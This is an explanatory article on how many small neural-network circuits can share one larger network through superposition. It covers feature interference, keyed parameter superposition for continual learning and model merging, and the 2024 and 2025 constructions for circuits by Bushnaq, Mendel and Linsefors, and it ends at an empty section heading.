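# Compressing many small neural networks into one network through superposition

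## Sparse activity, shared neurons and the packing problem

One large neural network can do the work of many smaller ones, which researchers call circuits. If each circuit has its own neurons, the large network is full once every neuron is assigned. Far more circuits fit if they share neurons, provided that only a few are active on any one input.

The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights what algorithm it runs. It grew out of attempts to explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggested that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger network, most of which is idle most of the time. Researchers can study mathematically how a network could do this, and how much it could hold, without knowing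 whether real models do it. From 2024 onward several did so, first on paper and then in code.

### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a fixed rule to the total. The usual rule in this literature is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero. For the whole layer,

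*y* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*),

where *x* is the incoming list, *b* holds the biases, and the weight matrix *W* has one row of weights for each neuron. A stack of such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. If every layer has D neurons, each matrix has D² entries, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has a million weights. Sharing exploits that gap between neurons and weights.

Transformers, the design behind most language models, also have a residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel. Each layer reads from this long vector and adds its output to it, using matrix multiplication for both. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the input embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer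 model, the earlier neurons outnumber the dimensions that carry their results by about a hundred to one.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as the presence of a dog in a picture. Networks often seem to represent a feature as a direction in the space of activations, with the feature's value given by the distance along it. If feature *i* has value *fᵢ* and direction *wᵢ* (a vector of length one), the activation vector is the sum of all the *fᵢwᵢ*. To read feature *i* back, one takes the dot product of that vector with *wᵢ*, which gives

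*fᵢ* + Σ *fⱼ* (*wᵢ* · *wⱼ*), summed over all the other features *j*.

The first term is the signal. The rest is interference, the unwanted contribution of other features, each scaled by the overlap between its direction and *wᵢ*. Interference also occurs between circuits, when one circuit receives signal from another because the two share neurons or directions.

Directions at right angles have no overlap, but D dimensions have room for only D of them. Superposition represents more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The squared components of a unit vector add up to one, so the squared component of a random unit vector along any axis averages 1/D. Since any direction can be chosen as the axis, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√D, or 0.03 when D is 1,000. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,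 restates the classical result that the squared overlaps of *n* unit directions total at least *n*(*n* − D)/D. When *n* is much larger than D, this is at least about 1/D per pair, so careful arrangement hardly improves on random directions.

These overlaps are tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are non-zero on any one input. Absent features add no interference, and interference terms from the features present partly cancel when their signs are random. In D dimensions, *z* other features of size one therefore produce an error of about √(*z*/D). With 1,000 dimensions, the error is about 0.1 when ten other features are present and about 1, as large as the signal, when a thousand are present.

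A ReLU can remove some of the remaining error. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two yes-or-no features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activation is *h* = *f₁* − *f₂*. ReLU(*h*) returns the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) the second, without error unless both are on, in which case they cancel and both look absent. If each feature is on one time in a hundred, independently, this error happens one time in ten thousand. The best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

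Training can find such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, but with sparser features it kept more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles. This doesn't show that real data are sparse enough, but some features surely are. Language models store information about people with only a modest public presence, whose names must appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the word pieces that such models read).

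### The packing problem

Now put circuits in the place of features. Suppose that T circuits already exist, each an MLP with L layers of d neurons, and that they compute unrelated functions. Their weights are fixed. The task is to choose the weights of one large network, with L layers of D neurons, so that it runs all of them and a linear map can read each circuit's output from the last layer, up to a small error. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) poses the problem in this form, with two conditions that give it its character:

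- Td is greater than D, so the circuits have more neurons between them than the large network can offer.
- At most *z* circuits are active on any one input, where *z* is much smaller than T. An active circuit is one that receives a non-zero input. The others receive zeros and ought to stay at zero all the way through.

The baseline is dedicated packing, in which every circuit has its own neurons. With D = 1,000 neurons and d = 4 neurons per circuit, the first circuit gets neurons 1 to 4, the second gets 5 to 8, and the 250th gets the last four, leaving none for another circuit. The circuits don't interfere with each other, so all 250 can be active at once.

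Dedicated packing seems to waste most of the network's weights. A circuit with four neurons per layer has 16 weights per layer, so 250 circuits use 4,000 of the million weights available, and the other 996,000 are set to zero to keep the circuits separate. A million weights would be enough for 62,500 circuits, but interference keeps the achievable number well below that.

The 1,000 circuits have 4,000 neurons in each layer, so each neuron in the large network must serve four circuit neurons on average. Sparse activity helps because most of the circuits that share a neuron are idle at any given moment. But nobody knows in advance which circuits will be active, so the same fixed matrix has to work for every possible combination. With *z* = 3, there are about 166 million possible trios of active circuits.

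### Why computing costs more than storing

Unlike the error for features in superposition, the error for circuits depends on more than how many are active. An absent feature has the value zero, so its direction adds nothing to the activation vector. An idle circuit should also have activations of zero, but its weights remain in the matrix on every pass and act on any input that reaches them.

Idle circuits still receive leakage from active ones. In a network of width 1,000 made of single-neuron circuits with weights of about 1, a circuit active at strength 1 leaks roughly 0.03 of its signal into each idle circuit because their directions overlap. The idle circuit's weights process this leakage like any other input, and about 0.03 of the result leaks back into the active circuit, or 0.001 of the original signal. That is harmless from one idle circuit, but ten thousand of them, with random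 signs, return noise of about 0.1, and a million return noise of about 1, which swamps the signal. In a network that only stores features, a million absent features would leave the typical error unchanged.

Signal leaks out of the active circuits in the first layer of computation and needs another layer to come back. *Circuits in Superposition 2* warns that experiments with a single computing layer therefore miss the largest source of error. The warning applies to the best-known early demonstration of computation in superposition, where a network computes more functions than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The straightforward method needs two neurons per feature, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so dedicated neurons would cover only 20 features. With sparse inputs, the trained network shared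 its neurons and handled more features than it had neurons. But it had only one hidden layer, so it never had to keep its results clean enough for further layers to compute on.

A counting argument that doesn't involve noise leads to the same contrast. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider networks that must compute a list of *m* logical ANDs, each over a pair of inputs. There are so many possible lists that specifying one takes on the order of *m* log *m* bits. If a single architecture can compute any of these lists when only its weights are changed, the weights must hold at least that many bits. A layer of *n* neurons has *n*² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, *m* can grow no faster than about *n*²/log *n*. By contrast, the number of features that *n* neurons can merely represent grows exponentially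 in *n*.

The bound applies to architectures that must be able to perform every task in the family. Shi and colleagues note that a particular task may need fewer neurons. The earliest general results on computing in superposition concern one such task.

### From logic gates to whole networks

That task is to compute the AND of every pair among *m* yes-or-no features. In a vision model, for instance, "wheels at the bottom" AND "windows at the top" might indicate a car. One neuron per pair would be enough, since ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1) is 1 exactly when both inputs are on, but 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, January 2024) introduced a method that needs fewer neurons, and *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, August 2024) developed it into theorems.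 Each neuron has connections of weight 1 to a random subset of the inputs and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both members of a pair gives approximately that pair's AND. Suppose that each neuron connects to one input in fifty and that only the features mentioned in each case are active. If both members of the pair and a third feature are on, the average is about 1.02, because one neuron in fifty also counts the third. If one member and a third feature are on, the average is about 0.02, and if two outside features are on and neither member is, it is about 0.0004. For a fixed sparsity and error, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log *m*, or roughly as √*m* if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These bounds describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that the logarithmic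 factor in the first bound is already about 25 billion for a million features.

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the method from AND gates, which have two inputs and one neuron, to whole networks. Each neuron of a small network has a corresponding group of neurons in the large one. Groups from different small networks overlap, and averaging over a group recovers the original neuron's value. If few of the small networks are active, most neurons in any group carry the right value most of the time.

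General circuits are harder to superpose than gates. A gate's answer is 0 or 1, so a later layer can round off an error of 0.1. Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers to do this, which lets them stack many layers of gates. A general circuit works with continuous values, where 0.9 may be the correct answer rather than a 1 with an error. Rounding therefore doesn't work, and the circuits themselves have to tolerate some noise. The neurons within one circuit also tend to fire together, so sparsity doesn't prevent them from interfering with one another. *Circuits in Superposition 2* therefore gives the neurons of any one circuit groups that do not overlap. This construction fixes a problem in the 2024 calculation, which had underestimated how errors build up over several layers.

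Bushnaq and Mendel observe that circuits could also run in sequence, with a later circuit taking an earlier one's output as its input. The method would then extend to any large computation made of small, rarely used parts. However, *Circuits in Superposition 2* cautions that its count of how many circuits fit in the network might not hold straightforwardly in that case.

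## Storing whole trained models under separate keys (2019–2020)

Before anyone packed small circuits into a large network, researchers had stored several whole networks in a single set of weights. They did this to address catastrophic forgetting, where training a network on a second task usually overwrites the weights that served the first. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) gave each task a full set of weights and added all the sets together, a method they named parameter superposition. Each task also has a key, which the paper calls a context, for retrieving its own weights from the sum.

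### Storage and retrieval

Suppose that K tasks need weight matrices *W₁*, …, *W_K* for the same layer, and that task *k* has an invertible matrix *C_k* as its key. The stored matrix is

*W* = *W₁C₁*⁻¹ + *W₂C₂*⁻¹ + … + *W_K C_K*⁻¹.

To run task *k*, one multiplies by its key:

*WC_k* = *W_k* + Σ *WᵢCᵢ*⁻¹*C_k*, summed over all the other tasks *i*.

Multiplying *W* by the key *C_k* cancels that key's inverse, which recovers *W_k* intact, along with the other models scrambled by keys that don't match. Since (*WC_k*)*x* = *W*(*C_k x*), the key can be applied to the layer's input instead, leaving the stored matrix unchanged.

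The simplest key is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each input to the layer. Storing a model flips the signs of some columns of its weight matrix, and flipping the same columns again restores them. The signs in every other model remain random, because the product of two independent random lists is another random list. If a neuron has M inputs that each contribute one unit, its total with the right key is M. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, leaving about √M, so each unwanted model adds noise of about 1/√M of the full signal. For K − 1 unwanted models, the noise is about √((K − 1)/M) of the full signal, or 0.22 for 50 stored models and 1,000 inputs. The noise is larger relative to the signal when the neuron's correct total is well below M. This is the square-root rule for features in superposition, except that every unwanted model adds noise each time the network runs.

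Cheung and colleagues compared four kinds of key, which differ greatly in size:

| Key | Effect on the layer's input | Numbers per extra model, for 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Rotates the whole vector at random | 1,000,000 |
| Complex | Multiplies each entry by a complex number of length one with a random phase | 1,000 |
| Binary | Flips the signs of random entries | 1,000 |
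| Powers of one key | Uses the *k*th power of a single complex key for task *k* | 1 |

In a network with 256 neurons per layer, rotations best preserved accuracy on the first task, followed by complex and then binary keys. But storing a rotation takes as many numbers as storing a new weight matrix, and complex keys double the size of the stored matrix because its weights become complex. The differences in accuracy almost vanished in larger networks, so most of the experiments used binary keys.

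### Training inside the sum

The noise estimate applies to models trained separately and then added together. Cheung and colleagues instead trained each model inside the sum, which makes the noise much less harmful.

While task *k* trains, the layer computes with *WC_k*, which includes the leftovers of earlier models. All four kinds of key preserve lengths, so a step of gradient descent on *W* changes *WC_k* exactly as it would change the weights of an ordinary network that started from the same values. The leftovers therefore act as an unusual starting point, and training fits the new task around them. For the earlier tasks, mismatched keys scramble the change to *W*, which adds a little noise. A finished model is thus degraded only by the models trained after it, so the first task is the most exposed.

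The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and made each new task by shuffling the pixels in a new fixed order. The network trained on 50 such tasks in turn, for 1,000 batches of images each. With two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons and binary keys, accuracy on the first task barely changed after training on the other 49, while smaller networks lost more accuracy. Averaged over the last ten tasks, accuracy was 97.6% with binary keys and 61.8% for an ordinary network. Two earlier methods, which restrict changes to weights that mattered for previous tasks, had reached 97.0% and 97.2%. This average favors parameter superposition, because at most nine tasks followed any of those ten.

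*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) ran a harder test, using rotations, the strongest keys, on 250 shuffled tasks. In a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, accuracy fell from 94.8% after ten tasks to 64.6% after 100 and 36.7% after 250. With two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, it fell from 97.2% to 87.8% and 61.1% at the same points. Separately trained networks stayed at about 95% and 97% respectively. Unlike dedicated packing, keyed storage never fills the network, but each new model makes the older ones slightly less accurate. A wider network delays this decline.

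Cheung and colleagues also tried tasks that blend into one another. They rotated the images slightly at every training step, completing a full rotation every 1,000 steps, and switched among ten keys that they reused in each rotation. An ordinary network's accuracy on upright images rose and fell with each rotation, while the keyed network kept its accuracy. Using 1,000 keys, one for each step, worked less well, probably because there were a hundred times as many models to interfere with one another and each received a hundredth of the data. Averaging each key with its neighbours recovered some of the loss by letting models for similar angles share what they had learned. In a comparable test by Wortsman and colleagues, with 36 tasks ten degrees apart, parameter superposition averaged 95.9%, against 98.0% for separate networks and 48.7% for one network trained on the tasks in sequence without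 keys.

The third experiment changed the labels as well as the images. Cheung and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photos and then on four separate sets of ten classes from CIFAR-100, for 20,000 steps each. With binary keys, accuracy on the first ten classes barely changed. An ordinary network lost much of its accuracy even with a separate output layer for each task, so the damage was in the shared layers. Five models are too few to show how many such a network could hold.

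### Masks over a random network

Wortsman and colleagues' method, SupSup, avoids forgetting by never changing the network's random initial weights. For each task, training produces a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some connections and removes the rest. One way to find a mask is to give every connection a score, keep those with the highest scores, and adjust the scores by gradient descent. A large random network contains so many subnetworks that some perform well without any training of their weights.

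SupSup learned 2,500 shuffled versions of MNIST at an average accuracy of about 93.5%, roughly one percentage point below separately trained networks. Parameter superposition, in a network with hidden layers of the same size, had already dropped to 36.7% at 250 tasks. SupSup stores what it learns in a separate binary mask for each task, applied to fixed random weights, while parameter superposition stores it in a single set of trained weights shared by all tasks.

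In parameter superposition, the keys are random and chosen before training, so everything learned is in the shared matrix, and the fall in accuracy as tasks are added measures how much that matrix can hold. SupSup keeps the shared weights random and stores everything it learns in the masks. The weights can be regenerated from a random seed, and another seed would have worked as well. At one bit per connection, the 2,500 masks take up about 100 megabytes, while the network's weights would take up little more than one. Accuracy doesn't fall as tasks accumulate because each task adds its own mask, so the result with 2,500 tasks doesn't measure the capacity of the shared weights.

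SupSup is better described as a way to compress each model separately, and it does that well. On 100 ten-class tasks made from ImageNet, a large photo collection, it averaged 89.6% accuracy using 195 megabytes in total, while separate networks averaged 92.6% using about 10,200 megabytes.

Wortsman and colleagues also tried storing the masks in a Hopfield network of fixed size, a memory whose stored patterns are the states it settles into. They recovered each mask by gradient descent. In this version the masks share limited space, but that space is separate from the network that performs the tasks. They tested it on only five tasks, each distinguishing between two digits, and accuracy averaged 97.4%.

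### How circuit packing differs

In keyed storage, something outside the network selects the model. Parameter superposition requires the task to be specified, but SupSup can infer it from the input, as it did in the test with 2,500 tasks. It runs the input through the network with an equal blend of all the masks, calculates which mask's share, if increased, would reduce the output's uncertainty fastest, and then runs the network again with that mask alone. Wortsman and colleagues report that this fails when models are overconfident on inputs from the wrong task.

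However the model is chosen, only one runs at a time. If someone tried to run two models at once in parameter superposition by adding their keyed inputs, *C₁x₁* + *C₂x₂*, the layer would return *W₁x₁* + *W₂x₂* plus noise. Both results would land on the same neurons, with no way to tell from the sum which part came from which model. Circuit packing keeps the results separable by giving each circuit its own pattern of neurons in a much wider network. With keyed storage, the network is only as wide as each model it stores.

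Changing the key also changes the function the network computes, since *WC₁* and *WC₂* are different matrices. In circuit packing, the weights stay fixed and the input alone determines which circuits run, even when only one runs at a time, as in the noise-free scheme of *Ping pong computation in superposition*. An idle circuit processes only leakage, whereas in parameter superposition the scrambled weights of every unused model act on the full input at every layer. Results about how many models fit under keys therefore don't carry over to circuits.

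### Fine-tuned models since 2025

Keyed storage has since been used to serve many fine-tuned models, which are copies of one pretrained model trained further on different tasks. These models share most of their weights, so a system can store the base model once and superpose the differences. Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *RanDeS*, did this with random sign flips, an idea they credit to Cheung and colleagues. They also shuffled each model's differences among layers of the same type. A seed regenerates both operations, so each additional model takes almost no extra storage.

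They tested up to 20 versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, an image-recognition model, each fine-tuned for a different classification task:

| Method, with 20 models | Average accuracy | Storage (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 94.2% | 25.84 |
| Keyed differences (RanDeS) | 93.5% | 2.87 |
| Merged differences with a mask per task (TALL-masks) | 93.2% | 9.25 |
| Differences added without keys | 73.8% | 1.59 |

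The method needed the same storage for 20 models as for 8, while the masks' total grew from 5.42 to 9.25 gigabytes. Zhou and colleagues added the models after training, so the models could not adapt to the noise. Storing the base model exactly probably helps, because only the differences interfere. The method also worked on text. Eight versions of the language model Flan-T5-base averaged 86.4%, the same as separate models, in a quarter of the space. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the random signs with random numbers from a bell curve, accuracy fell sharply, which they attribute to lengths no longer being preserved.

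Trained models can also be stored compactly without keys. TALL-masks extends SupSup's approach to trained weights, and *Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026) describes a close relative, EMR-Merging, which adds a scaling factor to each task's mask. The thesis *Model Merging* (2026) presents a method that doesn't superpose the models. It approximates each model's weight differences with low-rank matrices, which contain far fewer numbers. This retains 99% of the accuracy and divides the storage for the differences by the number of tasks, so the total is about the size of one model's differences, much as with keys.

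The newest work, *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026), uses no explicit key because the pretrained model itself acts as one. It started from seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different pretraining. For each of eight image tasks, every model got its own LoRA adapter, a small low-rank change to the weights. The seven adapters for a task were then summed, and the same sum was added to each model. Average accuracy was 90.06%, compared with 90.34% when each model had only its own adapter and 59.85% with no adapter. Adding only the other six adapters gave 59.91%, so nearly all of the benefit came from each model's own adapter.

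*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) offers an explanation that involves sign flips like those of 2019. Reordering an attention head's internal coordinates, or flipping their signs, leaves its output unchanged if the surrounding weights change to match. Separately pretrained models may therefore end up with unrelated orderings and signs, which scramble their adapters relative to one another as random keys would. If the orderings and signs are independent and uniformly random, adapters from different models should overlap very little. The measured overlap averaged about 0.001 between models, compared with 0.42 between two training runs on the same model.

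The plain sum saves no storage, because its rank grows with each adapter. Kawamoto and colleagues compressed it to the size of a single adapter and still reached 89.55%. But a single adapter of that size, trained on all seven models together, had reached 89.34% without superposition. The sum's practical advantage is that another model can be added without retraining the rest, though Watanabe and colleagues caution that weak interference may build up as more models are added.

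## The first general construction, for residual networks (2024)

Keyed storage runs one stored model at a time. In October 2024, Bushnaq and Mendel of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *Circuits in Superposition*, which describes a way to run several at once.

The circuits here have residual streams, unlike the plain MLPs of the packing problem, so each network has two widths. For residual networks, d and D are the widths of the stream in a circuit and in the large network, and m and M are the corresponding numbers of neurons per layer. Each circuit has *n* weights in total.

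For example, a large network with 10,000 neurons per layer and a stream of width 5,000 can fit 1,000 circuits by dedicated packing if each circuit has 10 neurons per layer and a stream of width 5. In this example, the aim is to fit 10,000 circuits, with at most five active at once. The network has enough weights for that. Each circuit has 100 weights per layer, half for reading from the stream and half for writing to it, so 10,000 circuits have 1 million weights per layer, while the large network has 100 million.

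### A random subspace for each circuit

Circuit *t* gets five random directions in the large stream, at right angles to one another. They form the columns of a matrix *Eₜ*. If *aₜ* is the list of five numbers in the circuit's own stream, the large stream holds the sum

*A* = *E₁a₁* + *E₂a₂* + … + *E_T a_T*.

Only the active circuits contribute, because an idle circuit's numbers are all zero. To read circuit *t* back, one takes the dot product of *A* with each of its five directions, which amounts to multiplying by the transpose of *Eₜ*:

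*Eₜ*ᵀ*A* = *aₜ* + Σ *Eₜ*ᵀ*Eₛaₛ*, summed over all the other circuits *s*.

The circuit's own activations are recovered exactly because its directions don't overlap with one another. Other circuits' activations add an error that Bushnaq and Mendel call read-in interference. Directions from different circuits typically overlap by about 1/√D, so another circuit's activations appear at about √(d/D) of their original length, or 3% in the example.

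The square-root rule for features applies here too, with a small subspace in place of a single direction. A circuit can use any representation inside its subspace, so its variables don't have to be sparse or correspond to single directions.

### Nine copies of every neuron

Neurons are harder to share than the residual stream, because a neuron applies its ReLU to the sum of its inputs. The 10,000 circuits have a total of 100,000 neurons per layer, while the large network has 10,000 per layer. If each circuit neuron were assigned at random to one neuron in the large network, about ten would share each one. Whenever two circuits sharing a neuron were both active, its output would be wrong for both.

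Bushnaq and Mendel therefore give each circuit neuron several copies and average them, as Hänni and colleagues had done for logic gates. For each circuit, they make a new random division of the large layer's neurons into blocks of m and connect the circuit to each block with probability (m/M) ln M. The example has 1,000 blocks of ten neurons and a probability of 0.0092, so a circuit connects to about nine blocks. In each of these, they randomly assign each of the circuit's ten neurons to a different neuron in the block. Every circuit neuron thus has about nine copies, and two neurons from the same circuit never share a neuron in the large layer.

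A layer of the large network then does the following for every circuit:

1. It reads the circuit's subspace and multiplies the result by the circuit's own input weights, which gives ten totals.
2. It sends each total to the nine or so copies of that neuron. Each large neuron adds up what it receives from all the circuits connected to it and applies the ReLU.
3. It averages the copies of each circuit neuron.
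4. It multiplies the ten averages by the circuit's own output weights and writes the result back into the circuit's subspace.

Everything before the ReLU is linear, so a single matrix can do it for all the circuits together, and a second matrix can do everything after the ReLU:

*W*ⁱⁿ = Σ *VₜWₜ*ⁱⁿ*Eₜ*ᵀ and *W*ᵒᵘᵗ = Σ (1/*rₜ*) *EₜWₜ*ᵒᵘᵗ*Vₜ*ᵀ.

Here *Vₜ* records which large neurons hold copies of which circuit neurons, and *rₜ* is the number of copies. Both sums run over all T circuits, active or not.

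Copying makes the crowding worse, because each large neuron now serves about 92 circuits instead of ten. The benefit of averaging has to outweigh this added crowding.

### When copies misfire

Read-out interference arises when an active circuit uses a neuron that also holds a copy for another circuit. That copy then carries the wrong value, an error Bushnaq and Mendel call a misfire. Each of the five active circuits uses any given neuron in the large network with probability 0.0092, so the expected number of misfires among a circuit neuron's copies is 5 × 9.2 × 0.0092, or about 0.4. Roughly 65% of these groups of copies have no misfire, 28% have one, 6% have two, and just under 1% have three or more.

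A misfire would replace the correct value entirely if there were only one neuron, but with nine copies it moves the average by a ninth of its size. The size of a misfire is also limited, because the ReLU never amplifies a change in its input.

At this width, averaging still leaves many errors. Of the layer's 100,000 groups of copies, about 900 have at least three misfires on a typical pass, so about a third of the copies in those groups are wrong. The argument concerns wider layers, where such errors become much rarer. With a million neurons and the same five active circuits, each circuit neuron has about 14 copies, and the expected number of misfires among them is 0.01. Three or more misfires occur in about one group in seven million.

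In general, the probability that misfires make up at least a fraction *c* of a group is below

(*e* *z*m log M / *c*M)^(*c* log M).

The expression in brackets shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M, and the exponent grows with M, so the probability falls faster than any fixed power of M. The number of groups, Tm, grows only as a power of M, so the chance that any group goes badly wrong approaches zero as the layer widens. This is why about log M copies are enough. The argument also requires the active circuits' neurons, *z*m in all, to be a small fraction of the layer.

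### From leaked signals to a count of weights

Read-in interference is the larger problem, because it grows with the total number of circuits. A large neuron in the example carries input weights from about 92 circuits. Each circuit's weights pick up a little from all five active circuits, so the neuron adds up about 460 terms, nearly all of them noise.

One commenter on *Circuits in Superposition* had expected far fewer terms, reasoning that only the active circuits' subspaces contain anything. The reply was that every idle circuit's subspace overlaps with those of the active circuits, so the input to its weights is never exactly zero.

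The size of each noise term depends on *a*, the maximum length of a circuit's activation vector, and *w*, the largest factor by which its input weights can stretch a vector. A circuit's own signal is at most *wa*, and a leaked signal is at most about √(d/D) times that, or 0.032*wa*. Independent random terms add up as the square root of their number, so 460 of them come to about 21 × 0.032*wa*, or 0.68*wa*, which is two thirds of the largest possible signal.

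For any sizes, the number of terms is *z* times T(m/M) log M, which gives

noise ≈ *wa* √(*z*Tmd log M / MD).

If the circuits can tolerate noise of size *ε*, then the large network needs

MD ≥ (*wa*/*ε*)² × *z*Tmd × log M.

The large network has 2MD weights per layer and each circuit has 2md, so multiplying both sides of the condition by twice the number of layers gives a condition on total weights. The large network needs about *z*T*n* weights, times the logarithm and the factor (*wa*/*ε*)².

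These two factors matter a good deal in practice. If noise must stay below a tenth of the maximum signal, (*wa*/*ε*)² is 100, and the example network holds about 220 circuits, fewer than dedicated packing allows. If both widths are a hundred times larger, the formula allows about 1.4 million circuits, while dedicated packing allows 100,000. The construction therefore shows how capacity grows in very wide networks but may offer no gain in modest ones.

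### Capacity follows weights

Dedicated packing fits M/m circuits if the neurons run out first. The new estimate, leaving out logarithms and constants, is MD/(*z*md). Doubling both widths of the large network quadruples its number of weights, so the new estimate also quadruples, while the estimate for dedicated packing only doubles. Because of the factor *z*, when five circuits are active, all the circuits together can have at most about a fifth as many weights as the large network.

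Bushnaq and Mendel suspect that a better construction could remove the logarithm and improve the constants. But they doubt, based on a counting argument like Adler and Shavit's, that any construction could fit circuits with more weights in total than the large network has. They summarise this limit as "there is no superposition in parameter space".

The construction also makes the large network's weights a sum of contributions, one from each circuit. Bushnaq and Mendel suggest that if trained networks have the same structure, researchers might be able to split those networks' weights into individual circuits.

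### What the circuits have to be like

The circuits can compute anything, but they have to tolerate noise. Bushnaq and Mendel assume that adding a certain amount of random noise to the totals of all of a circuit's neurons changes its later activations only slightly. The circuit most sensitive to noise determines *ε* for the whole network. Accepting less precise outputs allows a larger *ε* and so more circuits. Bushnaq and Mendel are fairly confident that circuits of different widths and depths can share a network, as long as each is much narrower than the large network and no deeper.

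The layers of a circuit don't have to match the layers of the large network either. If the large network has more layers than it needs, the neurons that stand in for a single circuit neuron could be spread over several of them. The residual stream at any one depth might then contain many partial results that make little sense by themselves.

Circuits can also run in sequence, and another commenter asked how this differs from having one deeper network. The reply gave an example from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. It has one detector for dogs facing left and another for dogs facing right. These fire more or less independently, and both feed a third detector that responds to a dog facing either way. The third is active on a different set of images from either of the first two, so it makes sense to count it as a separate circuit. If it is rarely active, the construction can handle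 it like any other circuit. *Circuits in Superposition 2* adds that specifying the connections between circuits also takes information, so the number of circuits that fit might change.

This does not show that trained networks work the same way. Bushnaq and Mendel chose the construction because it makes the proofs easy, and they expect that real networks of finite width probably do something else. Their analysis also ignores correlations between circuits, such as a tendency for certain circuits to be active together. It covers what a set of weights can express, but not whether training would ever find such weights.

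### Noise that compounds over layers

The proof goes layer by layer. It assumes that the stream entering a layer is the ideal sum *A* plus a small error, and must show that the stream leaving the layer has the same form. Linsefors reported in *All of Linda Linsefors's Comments + Replies* that this fails. Her calculation agreed with the published one for a single layer, but with more layers "the noise grows too much from layer to layer".

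When a layer reads from a stream that already contains an error, the weights of all T circuits also act on that error. Bushnaq and Mendel include this inherited error in their equation for the reading step, but their estimate of the total noise counts only the noise that the active circuits add in each layer. This is correct for the first layer, because the stream begins as an exact sum, with no error to inherit.

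In the example, almost 10,000 idle circuits pick up some leakage in the first layer. The output matrix writes their neurons' responses to this leakage back into the shared stream, just as it would for active circuits, so the second layer receives noise from thousands of circuits instead of a handful. Noise tolerance keeps the error in any one circuit small, but the small errors of all the idle circuits still add up in the stream. According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, unsuppressed noise grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is roughly three in this example.

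For logic gates, Hänni and colleagues limit this danger with correction layers, which let a deep network of width D emulate a Boolean circuit about D^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. The 2024 construction for general circuits has no equivalent to these layers.

Linsefors mentioned in the same comment that Bushnaq had suggested a different embedding that seemed to work. They published it in June 2025 as *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which covers MLPs without a residual stream. According to a footnote, the results also extend to residual networks, but only if the 2024 embedding is replaced, because it doesn't limit the errors.

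A correction note added to the top of *Circuits in Superposition* on 12 August 2025 says that some of the mathematics was wrong but that the main conceptual conclusions change very little. The most important conclusion still holds under the new calculation: the number of circuits that fit grows in proportion to the number of weights in the large network, and the circuits together can't have more weights than that network. In *Rotations in Superposition* (December 2025), which tests the repaired framework, Bushnaq doubts that any of today's models come close to this limit.

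## The corrected construction: assigning circuits to shared neurons (2025)

The replacement embedding applies to plain MLPs without a residual stream, so d and D again stand for neurons per layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq still gave each circuit neuron several copies and averaged them, but they assigned the copies using a rule that limits how much any two circuits can overlap, rather than at random. They also set stricter requirements for how idle circuits respond to noise.

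### One weight matrix for all the circuits

Every circuit neuron has S copies in the large network, and S is known as the redundancy. Three matrices describe what the large network does for circuit *t* in layer *l*:

- The embedding matrix *Eₜˡ* has D rows and d columns, one column for each circuit neuron. The column contains a 1 for each of the S large neurons that hold that neuron's copies, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by this matrix copies the circuit's d numbers onto S × d large neurons.
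- The matrix *wₜˡ* holds the circuit's own weights, which are fixed in advance.
- The unembedding matrix *Uₜˡ* is the transpose of *Eₜˡ* divided by S. Multiplying by it averages each neuron's copies, which turns the large layer's activations back into d numbers.

From the second layer on, the large network's weight matrix is

*Wˡ* = Σ *Eₜˡ wₜˡ Uₜˡ⁻¹*, summed over all T circuits.

Read from right to left, each term averages the copies of each of the circuit's neurons in the previous layer, applies the circuit's weights, and copies the results onto the circuit's neurons in the new layer. The ReLU then acts on each copy. If no other circuit interferes, all S copies of a neuron receive the same total input, so their average after the ReLU is exactly the neuron's value in the original circuit.

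Suppose S is 3 and a circuit has a weight of 0.6 between two neurons. In the large network, each of the three sending copies connects to each of the three receiving copies with a weight of 0.2. When the sending neuron has the value 1, every receiving copy gets 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, as in the original circuit. Each circuit weight thus takes up S² entries in the large matrix. With d = 4 and S = 6, a circuit takes up 16 × 36 = 576 entries, so 500 circuits take up as many as 288,000 of the million weights in a layer of 1,000 neurons, compared with only 4,000 for dedicated packing.

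### What the circuits must be like

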